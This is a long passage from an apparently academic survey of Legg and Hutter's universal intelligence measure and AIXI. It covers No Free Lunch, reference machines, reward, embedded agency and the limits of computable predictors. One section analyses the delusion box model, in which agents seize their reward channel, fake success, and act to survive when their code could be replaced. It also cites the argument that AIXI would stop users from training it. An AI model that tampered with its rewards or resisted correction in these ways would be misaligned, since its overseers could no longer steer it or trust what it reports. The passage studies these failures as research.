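Some critics reject the idea of general intelligence whatever the weighting. Like Chollet, they rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 result that no method beats any other on average over all problems. For example, suppose that three closed boxes each may or may not contain a coin, and that all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever a player finds in the first box, each unopened box still has an even chance of containing a coin, so reasoning cannot help the player decide which to open next.

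Bruce Edmonds used the theorem in 2006 to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Edmonds and Gershenson repeat the argument in general form in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012). They write that any algorithm, however clever, will have blind spots where another, possibly simpler, algorithm does better. They conclude that intelligence is relative to an agent's goals and environment. For example, rats can be better than people at finding their way through mazes, but this doesn't settle which species is smarter.

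Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem requires equal weights and their measure doesn't use them. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) states the condition more exactly as closure under permutation, which means that shuffling the values in one problem always produces another problem in the set. The universal prior weights such problems unequally. "Every box has a coin" has a shorter program than a long irregular arrangement, so with enough boxes, a run of coins is evidence that the next box has one too. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) answers the objection similarly, by limiting intelligence to the problems that arise in worlds with regularities. Edmonds and Gershenson are right about blind spots, which even AIXI has, but an agent with blind spots can still have a higher weighted average than its rivals.

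Hibbard proved a version of the theorem for agents and environments. He gave equal weight to all environments that have a fixed number of internal states and never return to an earlier state. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that pays 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is a twin that pays 0 at that point and is otherwise identical. The agent passes through the state at most once, so it can't learn which twin it is in before it acts there. Hibbard considers the set-up plausible. By one estimate the universe holds at most 10⁹⁰ bits, which would give it a finite number of states, and the second law of thermodynamics keeps it from repeating itself exactly.

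The theorem makes the reference machine matter more, though it does not refute the Legg–Hutter measure. If equal weights can make all agents equally intelligent, then the differences between agents must come from the unequal weights, which the reference machine determines.

### Do simple environments count for too much?

Environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, considers this a bias towards agents that are good at simple things. Hibbard had made a related complaint. In Solomonoff induction, programs are possible answers, and there are good reasons to prefer short ones. The measure of intelligence uses programs as questions instead, and longer questions tend to be harder, so arguably they should count for more.

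Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, as Hibbard acknowledges, because infinitely many weights with a finite total must approach zero. The limit of 100 bits is also less narrow than it sounds, because there are about 10³⁰ strings of that length.

A complex environment has very little weight by itself, but a large group of them can have much more. Suppose the agent must guess 1,000 random bits one after another, and the environment's program consists of those bits plus 30 others. Each such environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰³⁰, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so together they weigh as much as one 30-bit environment. However, their combined weight doesn't help to distinguish between agents, because No Free Lunch applies within the group. Averaged over all the possible strings, every agent guesses half the bits correctly.

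Alexander's objection is strongest when combined with the choice of machine. The constant in the invariance theorem can be far larger than 100 bits, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the environments that contribute most of the score. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, names AI as one of the fields where the constant is a problem, because AI often deals with short strings.

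### Is there any reason to expect a simple world?

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, one could still ask why short programs should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, first released in 2025, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski write that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They argue that people mean very different things by simplicity, and that the universe contains both simple and complex things. They accept that simplicity can be a sensible consideration when choosing between algorithms, for instance because some are easier to compute, but this doesn't imply that the world is simple.

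An example comes from Dominitz and Manski's own field, the analysis of incomplete data. Suppose 70% of the people in a survey answer a question, and half of those say yes. If nothing is known about the others, the true share of yes answers could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The simplest assumption is that the people who didn't answer are like those who did, which gives 50%. Researchers often make this assumption, and Dominitz and Manski think Occam's razor gives it a surface appeal. If the assumption is wrong, a larger survey with the same response rate won't reveal the mistake.

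Legg and Hutter have a good answer to the charge of vagueness, since K has an exact meaning once one has chosen a machine. They can also give a practical argument for the razor without assuming that the world is simple, because Solomonoff's method works for every computable process, though it makes more errors when the process is complex. This argument covers only prediction, and the dogmatic prior is a counterexample to any similar guarantee for agents that act.

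Legg and Hutter's remaining defence is that people consider it intelligent to use Occam's razor, as the "correct" answers in IQ tests suggest. This may justify rewarding an agent for using the razor, whether or not simple environments are common in reality. But they also call the weights a priori probabilities, and to justify that description they would need the foundation that Dominitz and Manski can't find.

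Dominitz and Manski point out that one can make decisions without a prior. The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest. Neither rule can replace the weights in Υ. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent has a worst case of 0. For every deterministic agent, there is a version of the two doors in which it opens the wrong one and loses everything, so all of these agents have the same maximum regret. These rules can rank agents only over a narrower set of environments.

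### The search for a natural machine

The obvious fix is to allow only reasonable reference machines. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's state-symbol complexity, which measures its size by its number of internal states and symbols. Nobody could hide a chess program in a very small machine, so this limit would exclude the machine in the toy sum. But it would still allow many small machines, and they would not all give the same scores.

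Another possibility is to choose a standard machine and accept another machine only if each can run the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. Judging by their figures, this test would probably also accept some bad machines. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard one. For the standard machine to run the dogmatic one, the interpreter has to describe the standard machine, the dogma and ε. A dogma as elaborate as expert chess would make that interpreter too long, but "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

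Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a single short program from dominating the score. He would also make observations and actions numerical, because numbers describe much of the physical world and let an agent recognise similar situations. Legg and Veness also chose one small language for their test. Such choices are sensible for a test, but Hibbard's are meant to favour environments that resemble our own world, so the resulting measure isn't neutral between all possible worlds.

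Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. On an ordinary machine, a string of a million coin flips has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) under the universal prior. The probability is more than a half on a machine that prints that string whenever its program starts with 0 and otherwise behaves like the ordinary one. Both machines are universal, and nothing in the standard theory favours either. But the strange machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the strange one.

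He turned this into a random walk. It starts with any universal machine, which is fed random bits that from time to time make it behave like some other universal machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would measure how natural the machines are. Averaging over all machines, weighted by those shares, would then give a complexity that didn't depend on any one of them.

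The walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructed an endless series of machines in which each is more likely than the one before to lead to the next, so the walk can follow the series and never return. He compares the series to a computer virus because each machine imitates many slightly altered copies of itself. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

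Müller also gives a reason to expect other attempts to fail. Strings are names for things, and we can always rename the things by swapping the strings according to a computable rule. A machine that prints the renamed strings is as good a universal machine as the original, but different strings are simple on it. A method that treats all universal machines alike therefore has no basis for preferring either set of names. Legg and Hutter knew of this work when they wrote their 2007 article, and reported that nobody had found an elegant solution.

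### Letting the environments vote

Alexander compared agents two at a time, as if in an election, instead of giving them numerical scores. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. Neither the margin of victory nor the length of the environment's program affects the vote. This method needs a rule for combining infinitely many votes into one result.

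With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem limits the options. Suppose that a preference shared by all voters must prevail, and that the result between two candidates may depend only on how voters rank those two. If there are at least three candidates, the only rules that always work make one voter a dictator. Alexander has three: "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". But Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that infinitely many voters allow other rules, each of which corresponds to an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is in effect a list of winning coalitions that meets these conditions:

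- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning coalition, but not both.
- A winning coalition still wins if more environments join it.
- The environments that two winning coalitions have in common are also a winning coalition.

If no environment can decide an election alone, the ultrafilter is called free, and no finite coalition can decide one either. This removes the problem with simple environments, since the finitely many environments below 100 bits can't decide an election even together.

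The ranking is still arbitrary, because different free ultrafilters can put the same two agents in opposite orders. Logicians have also proved that nobody can exhibit a specific free ultrafilter. The results can be strange too. Either the environments whose first observation is an even number form a winning coalition, or those that start with an odd number do. If the even ones win, an agent can do nothing in every odd environment and still tie with an agent that excels in both kinds. Alexander notes that a contrived reference machine could have nearly the same effect on Υ.

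Alexander regards the choice of ultrafilter as an advantage. He argues that if a concept unavoidably depends on arbitrary choices, its definition should leave them open as a parameter. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid free parameters and rejected geometric discounting because it has one, but the reference machine in their own definition is also a free parameter.

Dominitz and Manski have more recently proposed starting from the set of environments instead of the weights. They describe intelligence, broadly, as the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities. A person considers too few possibilities if they are certain without good grounds, and too many if they ignore credible information. In the survey example, a person who knew something about the people who hadn't answered could narrow the range of 35% to 65% without claiming to know the exact figure. Dominitz and Manski admit that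 this moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "credible" and "realistic", and they don't offer a score for comparing agents.

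## Reward as a stand-in for goals, and the agent as separate from its world

In every environment in Legg and Hutter's sum, whatever its weight, a stream of numerical rewards represents the agent's goal, and the agent's own computation takes place outside the environment. Both simplifications come from reinforcement learning, and both have drawn criticism.

### The case for reward

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe this intelligence, and it would have no practical effect. A tester therefore needs a way to give the agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words requires an agent that understands language, and this isn't very effective even with a dog.

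Animal psychologists solve this problem by rewarding the behaviour they want, usually with food, and Legg and Hutter adopted the same method. A dog's goal is always to get treats, but its trainer can give the treats for any trick. Similarly, the agent always maximises reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that animal tests have a drawback because they don't separate the ability to solve a task from the ability to find out what the task is. The universal intelligence score doesn't separate them either. A person who would win a game immediately if someone explained its aim loses reward while working the aim out.

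In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a much bolder claim for reward. They distinguish it from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent all goals. They propose that pursuing a single simple reward, in a rich enough environment, can produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff to keep other squirrels from stealing them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might learn enough language to predict a mess from conversation, and enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

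Legg and Hutter look for generality in performance across many environments, whereas Silver and colleagues expect it to come from the demands of one complicated environment. Their main example of success is AlphaZero, a program that received a reward of 1 for winning a board game, −1 for losing and nothing before the end. It discovered new opening sequences in Go and learned to balance attack and defence, although nobody had set these as separate goals. This is good evidence that one reward can produce many skills within a game, but extending the claim to all of intelligence is conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't show that rewards can express every goal, because hunger could make a squirrel clever without representing everything a person might want.

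### Goals that a reward signal can't express

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is a direct reply to Silver and colleagues, who had argued that a scalar, or single number, can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. A weighted combination works for someone willing to trade the objectives at a fixed rate, but not for someone who refuses to give up any safety for speed. Whatever finite weight safety has, a given gain in speed will outweigh a small enough loss of safety.

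*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be captured by a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose, for example, that an agent alternates between two rooms and has a fixed habit of going left or right in each. Its task is to make the same choice in both rooms, so left-left and right-right are good habits, while left-right and right-left are bad ones. A Markov reward function assigns one number to each choice in each room. The two good habits together use each of these four numbers once, and so do the two bad ones. The two pairs therefore have the same combined value, so the good habits can't both have a higher value than both bad ones.

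This doesn't affect Legg and Hutter's definition, because their rewards can depend on the whole history. For example, an environment can reward the agent whenever it repeats its previous choice. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks that have several objectives, involve attitudes to risk, or are "modal", meaning that they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Its results also concern Markov rewards, so they don't automatically apply to Legg and Hutter's definition.

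Some goals remain out of reach even for rewards that depend on the whole history. Suppose a driver is making a single trip and can take a short cut that leads to a crash 10% of the time. The driver wants to arrive as early as possible on average while keeping the overall chance of a crash to 1%. The right policy is to take the short cut with probability 10%. But if the driver takes it with probability q, the expected reward is

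q · (value of the short cut) + (1 − q) · (value of the long road).

This is a straight line in q, so the driver does best by always taking the short cut or never taking it, unless every q is equally good. The history records which road the driver took, not how likely the driver was to take it, so no reward based on the history can make 10% the single best value of q. Legg and Hutter's definition handles goals about what happens, but not every goal about the probabilities themselves.

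### Punishment and negative intelligence

Legg and Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent never receives a negative reward. Alexander and Hutter extended the range to −1. An agent whose rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever has no definite total reward, so Alexander and Hutter include only environments where every agent's expected total exists and lies between −1 and 1.

Every agent in this framework has a "dual", which responds to each reward as the original agent would respond to an equal punishment. If the reference machine treats rewards and punishments symmetrically, the dual's universal intelligence is the original's with the sign reversed. An agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as AIXI seeks reward would therefore have the lowest possible score.

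That agent learns and plans as well as AIXI does, so it seems odd to call it the least intelligent agent possible. Alexander and Hutter defend negative scores by arguing that the measure is about obtaining reward, but they acknowledge that average performance may conflict with the everyday meaning of intelligence. They also consider using the score's absolute value, which would rank AIXI and its dual equally. Even then, an agent that brilliantly pursues its own goal and ignores rewards would score 0. Universal intelligence measures both how capable an agent is and how far it pursues the goals it is given.

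Negative rewards also make it matter whether an interaction can end. In Alexander and Hutter's example, a player has no reason to stop using a slot machine where each play can only win money, up to a dollar, but should immediately leave one where each play can only lose money, up to a dollar. AIXI faces a version of this choice because some programs in its mixture stop producing output. The probabilities of the possible next observations and rewards then add up to less than 1, and researchers have interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and receives no further reward.

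In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance of what comes next. The agent can then evaluate its options by assuming the worst possible continuation. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. Successive rewards are multiplied by discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

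| Policy | Value if the end means death | Value if the agent assumes the worst continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The last column is higher for action 2 because the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives some reward. If the lowest possible reward is 0, as in Legg and Hutter's framework, both interpretations give the same values. If rewards can be negative, an agent that expects death to stop its punishment may seek death, whereas a pessimistic agent expects the punishment to continue. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to death, but they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

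Wyeth and Hutter also replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to each complete history of actions and observations. This lets designers specify a goal without a reward signal, though not every utility function has a best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. The agent always gets more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it never presses the button. The total reward never exceeds 1, so even Legg and Hutter's set of environments includes one with no best agent. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make almost no difference.

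### The delusion box

For simplicity, Legg and Hutter made the goal system that issues rewards part of the environment, though they thought it would be more accurate to keep it separate from both the agent and the environment. They recognized that people interpret events as good or bad internally, as with the pain of touching something hot, which suggests that reward might belong inside the agent. But they wrote that an agent with complete control over its rewards "could simply give itself constant maximum reward", and compared this to a person taking drugs.

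Placing the goal system in the environment doesn't put it beyond the agent's reach, because agents can change their environments. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users couldn't train it to do what they wanted.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this possibility into a formal model. They divided the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" through which all of its outputs have to pass. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace its observations and rewards with anything it likes. Ring and Orseau considered four agents, all based on AIXI:

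| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Total reward | Sets its reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a fixed goal early, judged by its observations | Shows itself observations that look like success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it consistently |

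The reward-seeking agent can prefer to use the box without being certain that it exists. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), so using it is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure.

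The goal-seeking agent can be much easier to lead into faking success, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If faking success takes one step and achieving it takes ten, the agent will choose to fake it whenever the chance of that working is more than 1 in 512.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from output it has programmed itself, because it learns by ruling out possible environments, which requires observations from the real one. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They present their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than formal theorems and proofs.

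In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser compares the reward-seeking agent to rats that could stimulate their own brains' reward circuits in a 1954 experiment. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, this agent keeps its ability to reason and can still receive information from the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, however, have to blind themselves, because they replace their observations.

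Legg and Hutter's measure does not count using a delusion box as failure. A computable environment can contain one, and an agent that uses it to give itself the maximum reward achieves the highest possible value in that environment. The knowledge-seeking agent scores lower if it gives up reward to keep learning. The measure therefore can't distinguish between doing a task and taking control of the reward signal that was meant to represent the task.

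The goal-seeking agent's behaviour shows that replacing rewards with a built-in goal isn't enough if the agent judges by its observations whether it has met the goal. Hibbard proposed "model-based utility functions", which assign value to the state of the world that the agent infers from its observations. An agent with such a function that understood the delusion box would predict that using it leaves the rest of the world unchanged, so it would gain nothing by using it. This requires an accurate model of the world, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a web page on the proposal, replies that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions could penalise programming the box, but the designers would need to know which actions count as tampering.

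Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only program that can replace the reward-seeking agent is a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. The agent gets the full reward as long as its code remains intact. Ring and Orseau conclude that a reward-seeking agent that knows its environment behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

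### Putting the agent inside the environment

In that model, the environment holds the agent's code, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the device. They objected that Legg's measure doesn't account for computing resources, and that AIXI, the agent it ranks highest, would compute forever without acting.

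They began by putting only the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes the next version of its program, and the environment determines which version it gets. In Legg and Hutter's framework, two agents that behave identically receive the same expected reward. But if the environment can read an agent's code, it can give one particular agent a reward of 0 at every step and all other agents 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

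Orseau and Ring's full model also makes the environment carry out the agent's computation. The value of a sequence of states is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ_(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the state of the agent's part of the world at step t, and ρ gives the probability of each possible next state. The utility function u measures how good the sequence is so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. There are no separate actions or observations, since everything the agent does is part of how the world changes. The agent's programmers choose only the initial program π₁, which has a limited length.

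Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells that includes a pattern called its heart, and it earns utility as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good initial program may have to detect and avoid them. After the first step, the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear.

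This model includes limited computing power, death and changes to the agent's own hardware. However, finding the best program requires a good description of the universe, which Orseau and Ring say they lack. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think the model captures all the problems of embeddedness but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

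### Recent work on embedded agency

Researchers call the general problem embedded agency, after 2019 work by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (cited in Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to understand. Demski and Garrabrant asked how such an agent should make decisions, model a world larger than itself, trust its successors and keep its own parts from working against it.

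Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player. AIXI can't easily include itself in its model of the world, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers.

The obvious remedy is to have AIXI predict the whole history, including its own actions, with Solomonoff's method. Wyeth and Hutter examine the usual assumption that this would fail. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI and test it in an environment that returns each action as the next reward. Some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI from ever learning this rule reliably. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it treats actions as given and predicts only the environment's responses.

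Joint AIXI might never choose those actions, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling its predictions so the probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. It is still unknown whether this holds for environments with randomness, or whether joint AIXI behaves well when it chooses its own actions.

Wyeth and Hutter are more positive about reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI introduced in 2015. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same device. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. It lets reflective AIXI consider environments that contain agents like itself. A program can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. A later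 design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and it plans only one step ahead. Its set of hypotheses must include an optimal policy, and reflective oracles can provide such a set.

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, extended these ideas to worlds with several learning agents. Each agent forms beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

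The effect is clearest when two copies of the same agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so it is the rational choice in classical game theory. But if an agent believes the other will make the same choice with probability c, it expects 3c from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) from defecting. Cooperating is better once c exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what its action causes, so it defects.

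The universal prior encourages agents to expect such similarities. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, whereas describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to an approximate equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, provided that these beliefs give some weight to the true universe. With reflective oracles, the agents' beliefs can meet this condition while covering every computable universe.

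These results largely solve the problem of how idealised agents can predict one another without contradiction. They don't solve the delusion box problem, because an agent that predicts its own actions may still try to take control of its reward. Reflective AIXI also has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which a machine makes itself better at improving itself.

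## What computable agents can and cannot do

By 2008 researchers had made several attempts to turn the theory of AIXI into practical methods, and Legg called the results "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". In chapter 5 of his thesis, he asked whether researchers had not yet found the right method or faced a more basic limit. He studied prediction because an agent that maximises reward has to predict, explicitly or not, the results of its actions. The chapter draws mainly on his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which grew out of a few short proofs that his colleague Alexey Chernov encouraged him to develop.

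### A sequence that contradicts its predictor

In this chapter, a predictor is a program that reads a finite string of bits and always returns a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if every guess is right from some point on. The assumptions favor the predictor, which has unlimited time, memory and data and only has to predict sequences that some program can generate. Nobody has to know when it has made its last mistake.

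Even so, every predictor fails completely on some sequence. Take a program that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, run the program and always write the opposite of its guess:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1010, alternating forever. Most people would spot the pattern at once, but this predictor gets every bit wrong. The same method works against any other program. Guessing at random hardly helps, because the method can estimate the probability of each guess and write the less likely bit, so the predictor does about as well as a coin flip. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this only because it isn't computable, so no program can run it and write the opposite of what it predicts.

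### How complex a general predictor has to be

The program that writes the contrary sequence consists of the predictor and a short instruction to flip each guess. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Suppose a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n bits or less. It can't learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. With c for the length of the extra instruction,

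n < K(contrary sequence) ≤ K(p) + c,

so p has a complexity of more than n − c. This is Theorem 5.3.3 of the thesis. Legg concludes that no simple program can be a very general predictor, even with unlimited computing power.

He also shows that about n bits are enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and looks for one whose output matches the data. Some programs will stop producing output, and because of the halting problem the predictor can't determine which. It therefore has a built-in number h, the count of programs that never stop producing output. It waits until h programs have produced enough bits, then copies the next bit from the first one that matches the data. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,020 bits.

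A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, and even a million bits is a small file, so length alone is not much of an obstacle. The difficulty is finding the right bits, because no program can compute h for every n. If one could, a short calculation could replace h, and the predictor would be simpler than the theorem allows.

### Complex sequences that are easy to learn

The theorem applies to predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn particular sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program can learn it by testing ever longer repeating patterns until one fits.

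Other sequences require a predictor about as complex as they are. For every n, Legg constructs a sequence with a complexity of about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He combines all the shorter predictors into one that follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far, then makes each bit of the sequence the opposite of what the combined predictor predicts. The predictor being followed is therefore wrong at every step, so each of the shorter predictors makes infinitely many mistakes.

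Sequences like this take an extremely long time to compute. Legg proves that a single simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, finds the first whose output matches the bits so far, and predicts that program's next bit. The proof also works with any other computable time limit in place of 2ⁿ. So a simple predictor with unlimited time can learn any sequence that a real computer could generate in practice. But after 100 bits, this predictor could need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one.

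The original problem returns when the predictor's time is also limited. A computer can run the predictor and flip each guess in almost no extra time, so a predictor that takes a second per guess fails on a sequence that can be generated at about one bit a second. In practice this limit is more serious than Theorem 5.3.3, because people could produce these sequences.

### Powerful predictors that no proof can identify

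For every n, there are programs that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, but Legg proved that there is a limit to finding them mathematically. For any formal system, such as the usual axioms of mathematics, there is a value of n beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular program has this ability.

The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose such a proof exists for n = 1,000,000. A search program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first that shows that some predictor has the ability, and print that predictor. The search program needs to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number n. If the rules take 900 bits and n takes about 20, the predictor it prints has a complexity of around 920 bits. By Theorem 5.3.3, however, the predictor must have a complexity of about a million bits,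 so the proof can't exist. Legg estimates that the limit is an n of about 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He states the theorem for any consistent system, but the argument also requires that whatever the system proves about predictors is true.

Legg took this to mean that people can't discover very powerful predictors through mathematics, and he extended the conclusion to powerful learning agents. That goes somewhat further than the theorem, which rules out proving one demanding guarantee. Someone could still build such a program without the proof, or prove something weaker about it, such as good performance on average or on all sequences that are quick to compute. Legg expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

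### AIXItl

Hutter had already designed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI described in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. AIXItl considers all policies whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. Each policy also estimates how much reward it will earn, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate. A bad policy could be selected because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and admits only policies that provably never overestimate their reward.

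AIXItl does at least as well, by this standard, as any policy within the limits that has such a proof. But Hutter puts the computing time at about 2ˡ × t per cycle. With l = 100 and a microsecond for each policy, one action would take some 40 quadrillion years. The agent also excludes good policies whose estimates have no short proof. Any particular version of AIXItl is a program, so there are computable sequences it will never learn to predict.

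AIXI is also harder to approximate than Solomonoff's predictor. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI has no "anytime algorithm", one that can give a provisional answer at any moment and eventually settles on the correct one. An agent that accepts an expected reward within some small margin of the best possible does have such an algorithm, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to settle in a reasonable time.

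### A learning rule that sets its own rate

Chapter 6 of the thesis began as another attempt to scale AIXI down and ended with something much more modest. It concerns temporal difference learning, a standard way to estimate how much future reward to expect from each state of an environment. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the usual method, TD(λ), makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α · E(s) · (r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

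V(s) is the current estimate and γ discounts later rewards. E(s) is larger the more often and the more recently the agent has visited s, so each update also corrects the estimates for earlier states. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and researchers have to tune it by hand.

Hutter had derived several alternatives in handwritten notes, and Legg checked them, picked the most promising and tested it. The new rule, HL(λ), follows from minimising the squared difference between the estimates and the rewards that actually come later. It replaces α with

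β = N(s′) / [(N(s′) − γE(s′)) · N(s)],

where N counts visits to a state. For example, let γ be 0.9 and E(s′) be 1. If the agent has visited s twice and s′ 20 times, the rate is 0.52. With the two counts swapped, it is 0.09. An estimate based on little experience therefore moves quickly towards one based on a lot.

Legg first tested the rule, HL(λ), on a chain of 21 states. The system moves up or down at random and returns to the middle from either end, with a reward of 1 from one end and −1 from the other. HL(λ) learned faster than TD(λ) and ended with more accurate estimates. With a low learning rate, TD(λ) reached its smallest error after about 4,000 steps and then got worse. On a chain of 51 states, no fixed learning rate made TD(λ) competitive. Rates that shrank over time brought it much closer, but none that Legg tried beat HL(λ).

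He then built the rule into Sarsa(λ), a standard method for choosing actions, and tested it on Windy Gridworld, where an agent crosses a 7-by-10 grid while wind pushes it off course. Over 500 runs, the new version ended with more reward than the best-tuned standard one, although it learned slightly more slowly at first and took 1.7 times as long per step. The results were less clear when the rewards changed every 5,000 steps, and Legg couldn't explain why HL(λ) did poorly in part of that test. The rule removed a real nuisance in small problems where a table can hold every state, but Legg acknowledges that its equations no longer look much like AIXI.

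### The first working approximation of AIXI

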